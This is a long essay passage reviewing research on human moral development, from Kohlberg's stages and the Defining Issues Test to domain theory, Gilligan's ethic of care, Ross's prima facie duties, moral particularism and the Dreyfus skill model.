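Most of the early evidence for the stages came from comparing children of different ages, which cannot show that any one child passes through the stages in order. In two studies that followed the same teenagers over time, most participants stayed where they were or moved up one stage, but some seemed to have skipped a stage and others had gone backwards, which did not fit the theory. Kohlberg responded by writing a more precise scoring manual and revising some of his definitions.

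Anne Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman reported the main test of the new manual in *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983). The researchers had re-interviewed 58 boys from the original sample every three or four years over two decades. They used seven of the boys to build the manual and the other 51 to test whether people move through the stages in order. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and only about 6% showed signs of moving backwards. Across nine dilemmas, participants reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time.

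Testing the manual on boys whose answers had not shaped it partly addresses any suspicion that Kohlberg adjusted it until it agreed with his theory. So do four other longitudinal studies that Crain describes, which produced similar results, although two of them found that up to 15% of people moved backwards. The order of the stages is therefore fairly secure, at least for people who answer this kind of interview.

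The 1983 results gave less support to the idea that people arrive at general principles. According to the summary by age in Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, Stages 1 and 2 declined sharply in early adolescence, while Stage 3 rose and then fell. Stage 4 kept growing, but became the most common stage only when the participants were in their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 did not appear until their mid-twenties and never became common. Most of these men had learned to consider society as a whole, but few judged it by principles that came before its laws.

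A later reanalysis pooled interviews that four research teams had collected over 30 years. It used the Rasch model, which estimates a person's ability, *θ*, and the difficulty, *b*, of reaching a given stage on a given dilemma. The chance that the person reaches that stage is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *θ*)), or 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is two points higher. Suppose that Stage 3 has a difficulty of 0 on every dilemma and Stage 4 a difficulty of 4. Someone with an ability of 2 would reach Stage 3 on any dilemma 88% of the time and Stage 4 only 12% of the time. As their ability grew, they would start to reach Stage 4 on all dilemmas at about the same time. If the difficulty of Stage 4 varied widely between dilemmas, people would advance on one dilemma at a time.

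The pooled interviews fitted the first pattern better, which supports Kohlberg's claim that a stage is a general way of thinking. They also confirmed the order of the stages. However, they contained evidence of an extra stage between 3 and 4, so Kohlberg may have miscounted the stages even if he was right about the direction of growth. Scores rose in a straight line with education but had a curved relationship with age.

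### Scoring complexity without moral content

All of these interviews are limited as evidence about where moral growth leads, because Kohlberg defined the higher stages partly by the ideas people express at them, such as universal rights. A person who reasoned intricately about honour or loyalty might not get full credit. Hierarchical complexity, a measure that the psychologist Michael Commons and his colleagues developed, avoids this problem by ignoring what an argument is about. A task belongs to a higher order of complexity if it organises two or more tasks of the order below in a non-arbitrary way. For example, a child who can add and multiply must still coordinate the two skills to see why 3 × (7 + 2) equals 3 × 7 + 3 × 2.

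Moral arguments can have the same structure. "Heinz loves his wife" and "the druggist owns the drug" are separate considerations, and a person coordinates them by explaining when a need is serious enough to override ownership. Scorers can apply the method to any subject, and Lectica's *Articles & media* describes one such system as suitable for "any knowledge domain".

Pollock, in *The Shape of Development*, summarises a 2005 analysis by Dawson-Tunik and colleagues, who used a system of this type to score about 750 moral interviews from several studies. They found good evidence that people develop in stages, staying at one level for a while before moving to the next. The scores do not depend on which values people hold, so they are better evidence of growing coordination than Kohlberg's own scoring, but they cannot show that people's values converge. Someone could score very highly by coordinating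 five basic values without reducing them to one.

### From stages to schemas

Rest and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota kept the general direction of Kohlberg's theory but dropped the idea that people move up one stage at a time. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) describes three schemas, general patterns of knowledge that people use to interpret new situations. The personal interest schema directs attention to what each person in a dilemma stands to gain or lose, the maintaining norms schema to established rules and roles, and the postconventional schema to ideals that everyone could share and question. People use all three in proportions that shift as they develop. In an invented example, a girl might rely on the three schemas for 30%, 50% and 20% of her judgements at age 15, and for 15%, 40% and 45% at age 25.

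The group measured these proportions with the multiple-choice Defining Issues Test. Its original version contains six stories with twelve statements each. The statements are fragments of arguments, often phrased as questions, and people tend to favour those that fit a schema they already use. For each story, the respondent ranks the four most important statements, which receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. A person who ranks postconventional statements first and third on every story gives them 6 of the 10 points each time, for a score of 60%.

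Respondents have to explain their thinking in Kohlberg's interview but not on the test developed by Rest and colleagues. Rest and colleagues think this is partly why postconventional reasoning is so rare in interviews and more common on their test. People may understand a principle well enough to recognise it without being able to defend it aloud. Recognition is also a lower standard, though, because a person who picks out a good principle from a list might never have thought of it alone.

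Education level accounts for 30 to 50% of the variance in scores in large samples that range from junior high school students to people with doctorates. Across a dozen studies totalling 755 students at liberal arts colleges, scores rose by about 0.8 standard deviations between the first year and the last. People who did not go to college also improved over a 10-year study, so schooling is not the only cause. But education may do more than speed up a natural process. Crain notes that researchers seldom find anyone beyond Stage 3 in isolated villages, and Kohlberg explained this by saying that care and empathy work well enough among people who all know each other. On that view, people turn to abstract principles when they have to cooperate with strangers, or when their teachers expect it.

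Scores on the test also correlate with political attitudes, at between 0.40 and 0.65, and people who favour the postconventional schema generally hold more liberal views. But Rest and colleagues argue that the scores predict other outcomes even after controlling for political attitudes, and that both conservatives and liberals can reason at either level.

Researchers who set out to repeat an early study of the test also challenged the evidence for the order of the stages. In 1978, Davison and Robbins had compared four groups, 160 people in all, and concluded that scores rise with age. The researchers pointed out that the oldest group consisted of 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students in moral philosophy, who may have scored well because of their vocation rather than their age.

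*Stages of moral judgment development* partly answers this challenge with a much larger dataset. It applied item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model, to 55,319 completed tests and found that the order of the stages fitted Kohlberg's well. The case for the order therefore does not depend on the 1978 sample. However, these tests cannot show that individuals pass through the stages one by one, and the repeated interviews remain the best evidence for that.

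Rest and colleagues also abandoned Kohlberg's idea of where moral development ends. They write that moral philosophers had largely stopped looking for a single foundational principle, and they cite Stephen Toulmin, who served on a US commission on research with human subjects. Its 11 members could agree about particular cases but not about the abstract principles that justified their conclusions. The postconventional schema therefore has room for utilitarians, libertarians and communitarians, provided they are willing to defend their ideals in open debate. A high score on the test shows that someone gives weight to principles of this kind, but not that they have only one.

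Rest and colleagues say that people facing real dilemmas rely on intermediate concepts, such as informed consent or confidentiality, because general principles are often too abstract to settle a case. A doctor who learns these concepts acquires more moral ideas, even if all of them could ultimately be based on respect for persons.

Research using the test has found that people who rely mainly on one schema, whichever it is, find moral decisions easier and make them more consistently than people who use a mixture. A person moving from norms to principles might therefore find decisions easy at first, harder in the middle and easy again at the end. This pattern resembles the rise and fall of rule length in the invented example of the child, the learner and the adult. It also means that we cannot use ease and consistency alone to judge how far someone has developed.

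### Gilligan's objection

In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that Kohlberg had mistaken one kind of morality for the whole of it. His original sample contained only boys, and his highest stages were about justice and rights. Gilligan described another way of thinking, the ethic of care, which centres on responding to people's needs and keeping relationships intact. This resembles Kohlberg's Stage 3, so women who reasoned this way could appear less mature than men.

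Gilligan's best-known example compares two 11-year-olds. Jake said Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy did not want Heinz to steal or his wife to die. She worried about what would happen to the wife if Heinz went to prison, and thought he and the druggist should talk until they found another way. Her answers looked less advanced on Kohlberg's scale, although she had thought about consequences that Jake ignored.

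Large samples do not support the worry about women's scores. Sex accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance in Defining Issues Test scores, according to Rest and colleagues. In the pooled interviews, older men scored slightly higher than older women after adjustment for age and education, but the difference explained only 0.3% of the variance. Kohlberg's defenders can add that the late version of Stage 6 includes benevolence as well as justice.

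These replies only partly answer Gilligan's objection. Men and women could get equal scores on an interview that overlooks the same concerns in both. Amy looked for a solution that would preserve the relationship between Heinz and the druggist, and an interviewer asking whether life outweighs property may treat this as avoiding the question. If care is a separate basic concern, mature people have at least two concerns to coordinate, which is also how Boyd describes Stage 6.

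### What became of Stage 6

In 1968 Kohlberg placed Richard, the young man who said that every life has value, at Stage 6. By 1983 he had removed the stage from his scoring manual. He and other researchers had not found people who consistently reasoned at that level, and he had concluded that his dilemmas could not distinguish it from Stage 5. He called Stage 6 a "theoretical stage" and scored all postconventional answers as Stage 5.

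Later writers moved further from the picture of one person applying one principle. Boyd argues that nobody can fully achieve moral objectivity alone, because each person's idea of what is fair or kind reflects a limited point of view that only other people can correct. *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* treats Stage 6 as a property of discussion between people rather than of individuals. If that is right, researchers could not detect Stage 6 by interviewing one person.

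It is also unclear how much the stages reveal about motivation. Kohlberg denied that they represent different motives. Boyd quotes Kohlberg's claim that people have "a primary motivation 'to do the right thing'", which Kohlberg compared to an infant's drive to understand the physical world. On this view, a person could pass through every stage with the same basic motive while their idea of what is right changed completely. Kohlberg also did not think that principles are always enough to motivate people. Kohlberg and Power (1981), in *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage*, doubt that Socrates or Martin Luther King would have sacrificed their lives for justice without some religious support for their principles.

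Repeated interviews with the same people, scored without regard to moral content, provide good evidence that people coordinate more points of view as they develop. The evidence that they end up with a single principle is poor, because few of the men in the 20-year study reasoned even at Stage 5, and researchers found no reliable examples of the stage that was supposed to contain the principle.

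## Domain theory's view that growth means coordinating several kinds of concern

Elliot Turiel, one of Kohlberg's students, wanted to explain how people get from Stage 4 to Stage 5. On Kohlberg's account, this is when people come to separate morality from the conventions of their society. But Turiel found that children as young as 4 could already separate the two, and that doing so could not account for the move between the stages. In *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, Nucci and Turiel (2009) explain that these findings led them to put aside the question of how morality changes with age and first work out what kinds of social knowledge children have.

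Domain theory distinguishes three kinds of concern. The moral domain covers welfare, fairness and rights. The conventional domain covers customs that help a group run smoothly, such as how pupils address a teacher. The personal domain covers choices that people regard as their own business, such as whom to date or which club to join. Domain theorists think each kind develops along its own path. Real situations often involve more than one kind, and the theorists think people mature largely by learning to take each concern into account and decide how much it matters in that situation.

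### Would it still be wrong without a rule?

To find out how a child understands a rule, researchers describe someone breaking it and then ask whether the act would still be wrong in other circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces these questions to philosophers' attempts to define morality. Children typically answer like this:

| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pyjamas to school |
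|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if the head teacher allowed it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at a school in another country with no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts someone | It is against the rules |

In many studies from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, most children gave these two patterns of answers by age 4. Kohlberg had thought that children under about 6 call an act wrong because adults punish it. A child who thought that way would give the same answers in both columns, since teachers punish both pushing and wearing pyjamas.

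The studies show that small children can sort clear cases, but Kohlberg's dilemmas were deliberately unclear. In one, Heinz had to consider a life, a law, a marriage and another man's property. Nucci and Turiel suggest that Kohlberg's stages roughly describe how people of different ages coordinate moral and non-moral concerns in such dilemmas, which would mean that he observed a real change but misdescribed it.

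If children have all three kinds of concern by age 4, later growth must mostly change how they combine them. However, the domains are categories of judgement, not of basic values or motives.

### Critics of the distinction

Turiel took his test questions from philosophers who had never agreed on what makes a judgement moral. Some later writers defend the questions by treating moral judgement as a natural kind, like gold. Just as scientists can start with obvious samples of gold and look for shared properties, psychologists can start with obvious moral offences and see which answers go together. The answers usually go together for playground offences, but when two research teams asked about adult offences such as whipping, slavery and wife-beating, the answers often did not. In one of the studies, people judged harmful acts less bad if the acts had happened long ago or far away. Other researchers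 dispute both teams' methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues raised a different problem in 1987. They questioned orthodox Hindus living around a temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, and Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. The Indians also thought it morally wrong for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, and for a widow to eat fish regularly, although neither seems to harm anyone or violate anyone's rights. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either.

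Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Indians believed the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite, which might lead her to offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. An American who came to believe these things might condemn the same meals without changing any values.

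Jonathan Haidt designed his stories about harmless but offensive acts, including the one about the dead chicken, to rule out this reply. He asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities whether anyone had been hurt. People in Recife, the poorer and less westernised Brazilian city, were more likely than Philadelphians to treat the acts as moral offences, and social class made more difference than location. But Haidt's test asked, among other things, whether the person should be stopped or punished, and people want to punish breaches of convention too. He also never asked whether an authority could make the act acceptable.

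In two later studies, Berniūnas and colleagues asked participants about both harm and authority, using acts such as eating a dead pet dog and cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many of the acts they called harmless. These results are the most direct evidence against defining morality by harm, fairness and rights, but two studies are not enough to settle the matter.

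The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks the test detects rules backed by strong emotion. He found that people thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own glass of water before drinking it, even if the hosts allowed it. They gave disgust as the reason, not harm. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment, they also asked whether the spitting had negatively affected anyone, and 71% of participants said it had affected the other guests. Those participants were also more likely to condemn the act when the host permitted it, so perceived harm may explain the answers.

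Turiel's team met a similar problem in 1991. Many American students said that incest was wrong everywhere, regardless of the law, but they usually justified this by appeal to custom, religion or what is natural. The team could have widened its definition of morality to include these judgements, but it kept the word "moral" for matters of harm, fairness and rights. The claim that morality concerns these things is therefore partly a decision about terminology.

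Nucci (2016) defends that decision in *Recovering the role of reasoning in moral education*. Haidt and others count concern for the sacred as a kind of morality in its own right. Nucci objects that anyone who gives it equal standing with fairness and welfare has no grounds for condemning religiously motivated "honour" killings. This is a reason to care about the boundary of morality, but it does not show where people draw it. A judgement can also be moral, as opposed to legal or aesthetic, without being right, so we can say that a killer is acting on a moral judgement and still condemn that judgement as terrible.

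If the critics are right, many people have more kinds of concern to coordinate than domain theory lists. This dispute has less effect on the main evidence about how coordination develops, because that evidence comes from stories about hitting, keeping someone's money and helping an injured child.

### The ten-dollar note on the bus

Nucci and Turiel reported early results of this research in their 2009 article. They and Alona Roded published the full study in 2017 as *Continuities and Discontinuities in the Development of Moral Judgments*. The researchers compared children aged 7–8, 10–11, 13–14 and 16–17, from varied ethnic backgrounds, in cities and suburbs in two regions of the United States.

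In the story about money, a child wants to go on an outing with friends but is $10 short. The child gets on an empty bus. Another passenger boards, reaches for the fare and drops a ten-dollar note, and neither the passenger nor the driver notices. The child can say something or keep quiet and take the money. A second story is about hitting, and a third is about someone who comes across a child who has fallen and is in pain.

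The researchers varied what else was at stake in the stories, as Lapsley, LaPorte and Kelley describe in *Moral Cognition in Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood*. In the simplest helping story, nothing stands in the way of fetching the injured boy's parents. In another version, the character would miss a tryout and might lose a place on a team, and in a third, the character's brother might lose his place. The hitting stories include an unprovoked blow, one in self-defence and one to protect another child.

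The other child also varied, and could be an ordinary child, one who had earlier teased or slapped the main character, or a vulnerable one, such as a child who dropped money because of a disability or hit people because he could not control his emotions. The researchers asked what the main character should do and whether he or she had a right to do otherwise.

Age made little difference when nothing complicated the choice. Nearly everyone condemned unprovoked hitting and thought the character should help an injured child if helping required no sacrifice. Age also made little difference when the other child was vulnerable. At every age, at least 85% said it would be wrong not to help a vulnerable child, and at least 90% said it would be wrong to hit one back.

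The age groups differed most over money dropped by an ordinary child or by one who had been unkind. Most 8-year-olds said the character had no right to keep it. More than half of the 14-year-olds said the character had that right, while most 16- and 17-year-olds said the character did not. The helping stories produced a similar pattern when helping required a sacrifice: 14-year-olds were less than half as likely as the youngest and oldest groups to say the character was obliged to help. Moral choices therefore followed a U-shaped pattern with age, declining in early adolescence and then rising.

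Judgments about hitting followed the same pattern, but more weakly. At least half of each age group claimed a right to hit back in self-defence, but children between 10 and 14 claimed it more often than 8- or 16-year-olds. Fewer approved of hitting to protect someone else, and three-quarters of the 8- and 16-year-olds said it was wrong.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Mara's answers at 8, 14 and 30 follow this pattern, and real children's explanations show why the youngest and oldest groups are less alike than their verdicts suggest. One 8-year-old boy said "He's stealing", treating keeping the note as no different from taking it out of the passenger's pocket.

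The 14-year-olds noticed that the character had not taken anything from anyone. One boy said the money was "in nowhere land", and another said, "It's his choice. It is a free country." Young teenagers claim more and more decisions as their own, and Nucci and Turiel think they confuse having a choice with having a moral right to choose either way. Nearly all of these teenagers would have returned money to a disabled child, so they were not simply selfish.

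Like the 14-year-olds, a 17-year-old saw a difference between finding and taking. But the 17-year-old thought it mattered less than knowing who owned the note, so it did not change the verdict: "It's not like breaking into someone's house, but it's still stealing".

The 2017 study sorted such answers into three levels. At the first, people judge a situation by its obvious moral feature alone. At the second, they see several relevant features but have no consistent way of relating them. At the third, they weigh the features and reach a clear answer. In his 2016 article, Nucci places these levels at roughly ages 8–10, 12–14 and 15–17.

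He describes a similar swing in how young people think about conventions. At 10–12, they follow conventions because people in charge make rules to keep order. At 12–14, they dismiss conventions as nothing but orders from authority. By 14–16, they understand that a convention can be arbitrary and still help people know what to expect of one another. In both domains, young people begin to doubt a simple rule when they see what it leaves out, then come to accept much of it again for a better reason.

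### Is the 17-year-old's morality simpler?

The 17-year-old's rule seems to have one more condition than the 8-year-old's. The child's rule is something like "keeping what isn't yours is stealing", while the 17-year-old adds that you know whose it is, which implies that keeping found money might be fine if nobody could tell who had lost it. The 14-year-olds' rule is longer still. They would allow the character to keep the money unless the owner was vulnerable, and even when the owner was vulnerable, many were unsure whether keeping it was wrong or merely less than ideal. So rule length probably rises between 8 and 14 and then falls part of the way back by 17.

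The considerations behind each judgement are harder to count. The 17-year-old mentions more features of the case than the 8-year-old, but the 14-year-olds took the most into account, because their verdicts depended heavily on who had dropped the money. Most of the youngest and oldest participants said there was no right to keep it, even if the owner had been unkind.

The stories may have hidden a difference between the age groups, because the character always knew who had dropped the note. Researchers could test this by adding a version in which the character finds a note on an empty bus. If the 17-year-olds allowed the character to keep it and the 8-year-olds did not, the older group's verdicts would depend on something the younger group ignored. If both groups still said no, the extra condition would have been part of the 17-year-old's explanation but not of the rule that produced the verdict.

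The hitting stories also cast doubt on the idea that young children judge by a single feature. At least half of the 8-year-olds thought it was all right to hit back, but almost none thought so when the child who hit first could not control his emotions. As a group, they took both provocation and vulnerability into account. They may coordinate two concerns quite well in a situation as familiar as a playground fight, but have more trouble with lost property.

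Another problem is that the third level requires a clear resolution. A thoughtful adult who sees all sides of a case and remains torn would look much like a 13-year-old who cannot relate them. The scoring therefore builds in the assumption that maturity brings resolution, and the finding that older teenagers resolve more cases cannot by itself support it. The teenagers' explanations are better evidence because they show how the teenagers took into account the concerns that weighed against their answers.

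### What a comparison of ages can show

Like the early evidence for Kohlberg's stages, the study compared different children at each age, so it doesn't show that each child goes through all three levels. In an invented example, 10% of 8-year-olds, 55% of 14-year-olds and 25% of 17-year-olds claim a right to keep the money. Every child might go through a phase of claiming it, some earlier and some later. Or 45% of children might never claim it, while 25% start in their early teens and never stop. Both would produce the same U. Repeated interviews with the same children, like Kohlberg's, would distinguish these cases.

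Nucci and Turiel also point out that some of the dip could be due to chance. An 8-year-old who sees only one relevant feature will nearly always give the same answer, but a 14-year-old who sees two and cannot rank them might give either answer, so about half of the group would give each. If so, the same teenager should often answer differently when asked again a week later, while one who really believes that finders have a right to lost money should usually give the same answer.

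The wording of the question may also matter. In *Is It Good to be Good?*, a dissertation that Turiel supervised, Zhou (2026) used a similar story with 32 children aged 11 to 14, 39 students aged 18 to 24 and 40 adults aged 34 to 67. A girl called Judy sees another girl drop a $10 note at a playground. In one version Judy is rich, and in the other she is $10 short of the price of a concert ticket. Zhou asked what Judy should do and whether it would be all right to keep the money, but not whether she had a right to it. Nearly everyone said she should return it, and the great majority said keeping it would not be all right.

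Zhou's sample of children was small and came mainly from parents' networks around San Francisco. Still, the dip should appear in children of about 13, which is the age of these children. Perhaps young teenagers mostly agree with adults about what Judy should do but differ over what "a right" means. One 14-year-old girl in the earlier study said the character could keep the money but that "the right thing to do would be to give it back". Nucci and Turiel did find some doubt in this age group about whether keeping the money was wrong, but the ages differed more on the question about rights.

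### Coordination after adolescence

Nucci suspects that the basic structure of moral thinking stops changing after adolescence, and that adults mainly apply it to new situations and revise their views by talking to other people. Their judgments about particular cases still change. Nucci and Turiel cite research in which helping declined again in people's early twenties. In Zhou's study, all the children said that someone should help a boy pick up his dropped stationery even if it meant missing a bus and waiting 15 minutes, but only about half of the older adults agreed. When helping meant missing a football tryout and any chance of joining the team, 31% of children, 10% of students and 20% of older adults said the person should help.

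These results do not suggest that moral concerns override other concerns steadily more often as people mature, and coordination theory does not require this. Research on judgements about lying supports the same conclusion. When Perkins and Turiel asked teenagers about deceiving their parents, almost all accepted lying to avoid obeying a parent's order to fight or to discriminate by race. Most also accepted lying about whom they dated, but most rejected lying about schoolwork or riding a motorcycle, where they thought parents had a legitimate say. The 16- and 17-year-olds accepted lies about dating, schoolwork and motorcycles more often than the 12- and 13-year-olds did. In a separate study of marriages in which only one partner had a job, nearly everyone accepted a spouse's lie about attending Alcoholics Anonymous, and older married adults were more accepting of some lies than undergraduates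 were.

People give honesty different weight with a parent, a friend and a spouse, and this variation continues into adulthood. Sidgwick would say that a single concern for happiness explains the different weights. Domain theorists would say that people are balancing honesty against welfare, personal freedom and fairness in an unequal relationship. We cannot tell from people's verdicts alone which explanation is right.

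The theory's flexibility also makes it hard to test. If both a rise and a fall in helping can result from better coordination, neither is evidence for it. We need an independent way to tell whether a person coordinates concerns well. In *Looking Back and Moving Forward*, Turiel (2024) draws lessons from earlier theories, including Piaget's idea that actions and judgements shape each other and Kohlberg's interest in why one level of development is more adequate than the last. The 17-year-old's answer about the note is more adequate in a fairly clear sense, since it deals with an objection the 8-year-old has not noticed. It is much less clear that an adult who would rather catch the bus than pick up a boy's pencils has coordinated concerns better than a child who would stop.

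Domain theory has better support for its claim that mature people keep moral and personal concerns separate. Zhou asked whether a head teacher should give a fellowship to an unqualified student in return for a bribe. When the bribe was a large sum of money, many people said taking it would be good for him, but they overwhelmingly said he should refuse it. In the helping stories, by contrast, people who thought helping would be bad for the character usually thought he was free not to help. People considered the character's interests in both cases, but gave them much more weight when the alternative was helping a stranger than when it was refusing a bribe.

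This counts against the idea that people come to see morality as a form of self-interest, but Ngo's account of value systematization does not depend on that idea. Welfare, fairness and rights are all moral concerns, and someone might reduce them to a single concern for welfare while still weighing it against friendships, customs and a wish to get home on time. Research on coordination is mostly about how people relate moral concerns to other kinds, so it provides little evidence about whether the moral concerns themselves become fewer.

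## The view that mature moral judgement cannot be reduced to principles

Research on how people coordinate moral and other concerns leaves open whether the moral concerns could merge into one. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought they could not. John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy later went further and denied that a good person's moral knowledge takes the form of principles, and Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus compared that knowledge with a grandmaster's feel for chess.

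### Several duties and no formula for combining them

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you come across an accident whose victims you could help. Almost everyone thinks you should stop. Utilitarians say this is because stopping does more good. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, thought instead that you have separate duties to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that relieving distress is more pressing here.

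To decide between these explanations, Ross imagined that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom you have promised nothing. A utilitarian should break the promise, but Ross thought that only a much larger gain would justify doing so. Utilitarians can reply that keeping promises builds trust and breaking them destroys it. If these effects are worth *x* and *y* units, the totals become 1,000 + *x* and 1,001 − *y*, and keeping the promise may do more good. Ross answered by raising the benefit to B to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. Breaking the promise then produces *z* more units of good, so the utilitarian must break it, however small *z* is.

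Ross's case directly challenges Sidgwick, who thought people settle conflicts between rules by asking what would make everyone happier. In this case, keeping a promise conflicts with happiness itself, and Ross holds that the promise should be kept unless breaking it would produce a large gain in happiness.

Ross listed seven kinds of duty: keeping promises (which includes telling the truth), making up for wrongs, showing gratitude, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring anyone. He called them *prima facie* duties. Each would settle what you ought to do if nothing else about the act mattered morally. He thought some duties are usually stricter than others, so that avoiding harm normally comes before helping, but he found no principle that settles conflicts between them. He compared the problem to judging a poem, where we may know which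 qualities make it beautiful and which spoil it but still be unable to calculate how beautiful it is as a whole.

Ross's account of growing up includes some simplification. We first see that it is right to keep this promise, then that one, and only later that promises bind us as such, much as children learn from matches and balls that two and two make four. Many particular judgements reduce to about seven principles, but no further. His evidence for this limit is partly personal. He reports that he genuinely tried to give up the belief that promises bind us in themselves, and could not. He expected, without asking others, that most people would find the same.

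### Considerations that change sides

For Ross, the fact that you promised to do something always counts in favour of doing it, even when other duties outweigh it. Dancy argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that no feature has to count the same way in every case. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, which is normally a reason to do it. If the person is sweating because he is torturing somebody, a follower of Ross might say that there is still a small reason to wipe his brow, outweighed by his crimes, but Dancy thinks there is no reason at all.

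A reason for a belief can become a reason against it. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you believe you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue. Dancy sees no reason why moral considerations should be more rigid.

Defenders of principles might say that a promise always gives you a reason to act, provided that the act is not immoral and nobody forced you to promise. Dancy replies that the absence of force only allows the promise to be a reason, and is not itself a reason to keep it. This distinction does not affect the number of considerations per judgement, because a researcher could change the verdict by changing either the promise or the absence of force.

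Reversals also do not prove that there is no rule. The drug example follows a short rule: a thing is the colour it looks unless you have taken the drug, in which case it is the other colour. But reversals make rules longer and harder to learn. In Feldman's experiments with imaginary amoebas, people found the ten-term category, where changing any single feature always changed the answer, especially hard. If moral considerations reversed each other that thoroughly, children would probably struggle to learn right from wrong by example. Dancy's cases are therefore better evidence that moral rules are long than that there are none.

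McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued more directly that nobody could reduce a mature moral outlook to a code of rules. However subtle the code, he thought, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong even to its author. In his view, this could happen without the author changing their mind, because the code had never fully captured what they believed.

McDowell argued that a good person can be consistent even if there is no code to follow, using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who has been adding 2 reaches 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is going on in the same way. Everything he did before 1,000 fitted the rule, so nobody could have been certain from his behaviour that he would continue correctly. McDowell thinks we can rely on each other to continue correctly because we share a sense of what is similar to what.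 If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, it is not irrational to depend on it in ethics. This is a good argument that people can be consistent without consulting a formula, but it does not show that no formula fits their behaviour, since "add 2" accurately describes what most people do.

McDowell argues that a kind person has to notice when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings, so nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. He concludes that the virtues are all aspects of "a single complex sensitivity". When this sensitivity works well, one fact about a situation stands out and moves the person to act. For a courageous person who stands firm, the danger is "silenced", which means that for the moment it is no reason to run, rather than a reason outweighed by the reasons for staying. On this view, someone who has to fight the urge to run has self-control but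 not virtue.

This makes one prediction of the compression view harder to test. If Mara felt no reluctance about telling the dying Jonas that his dull novel was wonderful, she might no longer value honesty for its own sake. Or, on McDowell's account, she might still value it but see no reason to be honest in this case. To tell which, we would have to see whether honesty motivated her in other cases.

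### Moral judgement as a skill

In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five levels of skill and suggested that people pass through similar levels in ethics.

| Level | Chess | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Exchange pieces whenever you gain more points than you lose | Change gear at a fixed speed |
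| Advanced beginner | Attack when the king's side looks weak | Change up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Choose a plan, such as attacking the king, and ignore whatever does not bear on it | Work out that you are going too fast for the bend, then decide how to slow down |
| Proficient | See at once that you should attack, then work out how | Sense that you are going too fast, then decide how to slow down |
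| Expert | See the best move | Lift your foot without thinking about it |

In Dreyfus and Dreyfus's moral example, a child learns never to lie. A killer asks where the child's friend is hiding, the child tells the truth, and the friend dies. The child regrets it and adopts a more flexible maxim, such as never lying unless the truth might seriously hurt someone. This maxim eventually leads to regret too. After enough experience, the person tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting any maxim. They think experts gradually divide similar situations into smaller classes, each with its own response. This differentiation need not lead to a principle that unites the classes.

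They also tested Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He had to add up numbers he heard as beeps, at about one number a second, while taking only five seconds over each move. He more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan evidently did not need much conscious analysis to play well, but his intuitions may still have followed rules he was unaware of.

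If ethics is a skill of this kind, Kohlberg put the stages of moral growth in the wrong order. Dreyfus and Dreyfus think beginners need strict rules, and experts need them again only in situations unlike any they have met. Similarly, a chess master has to fall back on analysis when given a problem that would never arise in a normal game. Kohlberg asked teenagers about stealing a drug for a dying wife, a decision few of them had faced, so his interviews may have shown how people reason when they can't rely on moral skill.

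What counts as success is much less clear in ethics than in driving, where a bad driver skids. Hubert Dreyfus told Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), in *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, that he could find no outside test of ethical expertise, and that only ethical experts can recognise one another. He described videos of paramedics giving CPR. Competent viewers mistook other competent paramedics for experts because those paramedics followed the rules, and only the experts identified the real experts. But we can also check a paramedic's skill by whether patients survive, while a moral learner has to rely on feeling regret and satisfaction when their culture thinks it appropriate. In a slave-owning society, the recognised experts might approve of one another's judgements and never regret owning slaves. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accept that criticism of a culture's justice needs support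 from outside their model. The model may therefore describe fluency in a community's morality, which is not quite the same as moral maturity.

### One aim and many exceptions

A commenter challenged Ngo's claim that people resolve conflicts between values by finding a simpler value, quoting the chess player Josh Waitzkin on how he learned the game. Waitzkin first learned that each piece has a fixed value. He later found that a rook works better with a bishop than with a knight, while a queen tends to do slightly better with a knight. Then he learned exceptions to those principles, and exceptions to the exceptions, until he no longer had to think about most of them. If moral judgement develops in the same way, experience should make people's rules finer, more implicit and full of exceptions.

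Someone replied that chess does have one simple value, winning, and that a strong player breaks a principle learned early only because doing so helps to win. The first commenter answered that people learn in the same way whether the feedback is a lost game or a feeling that something went wrong.

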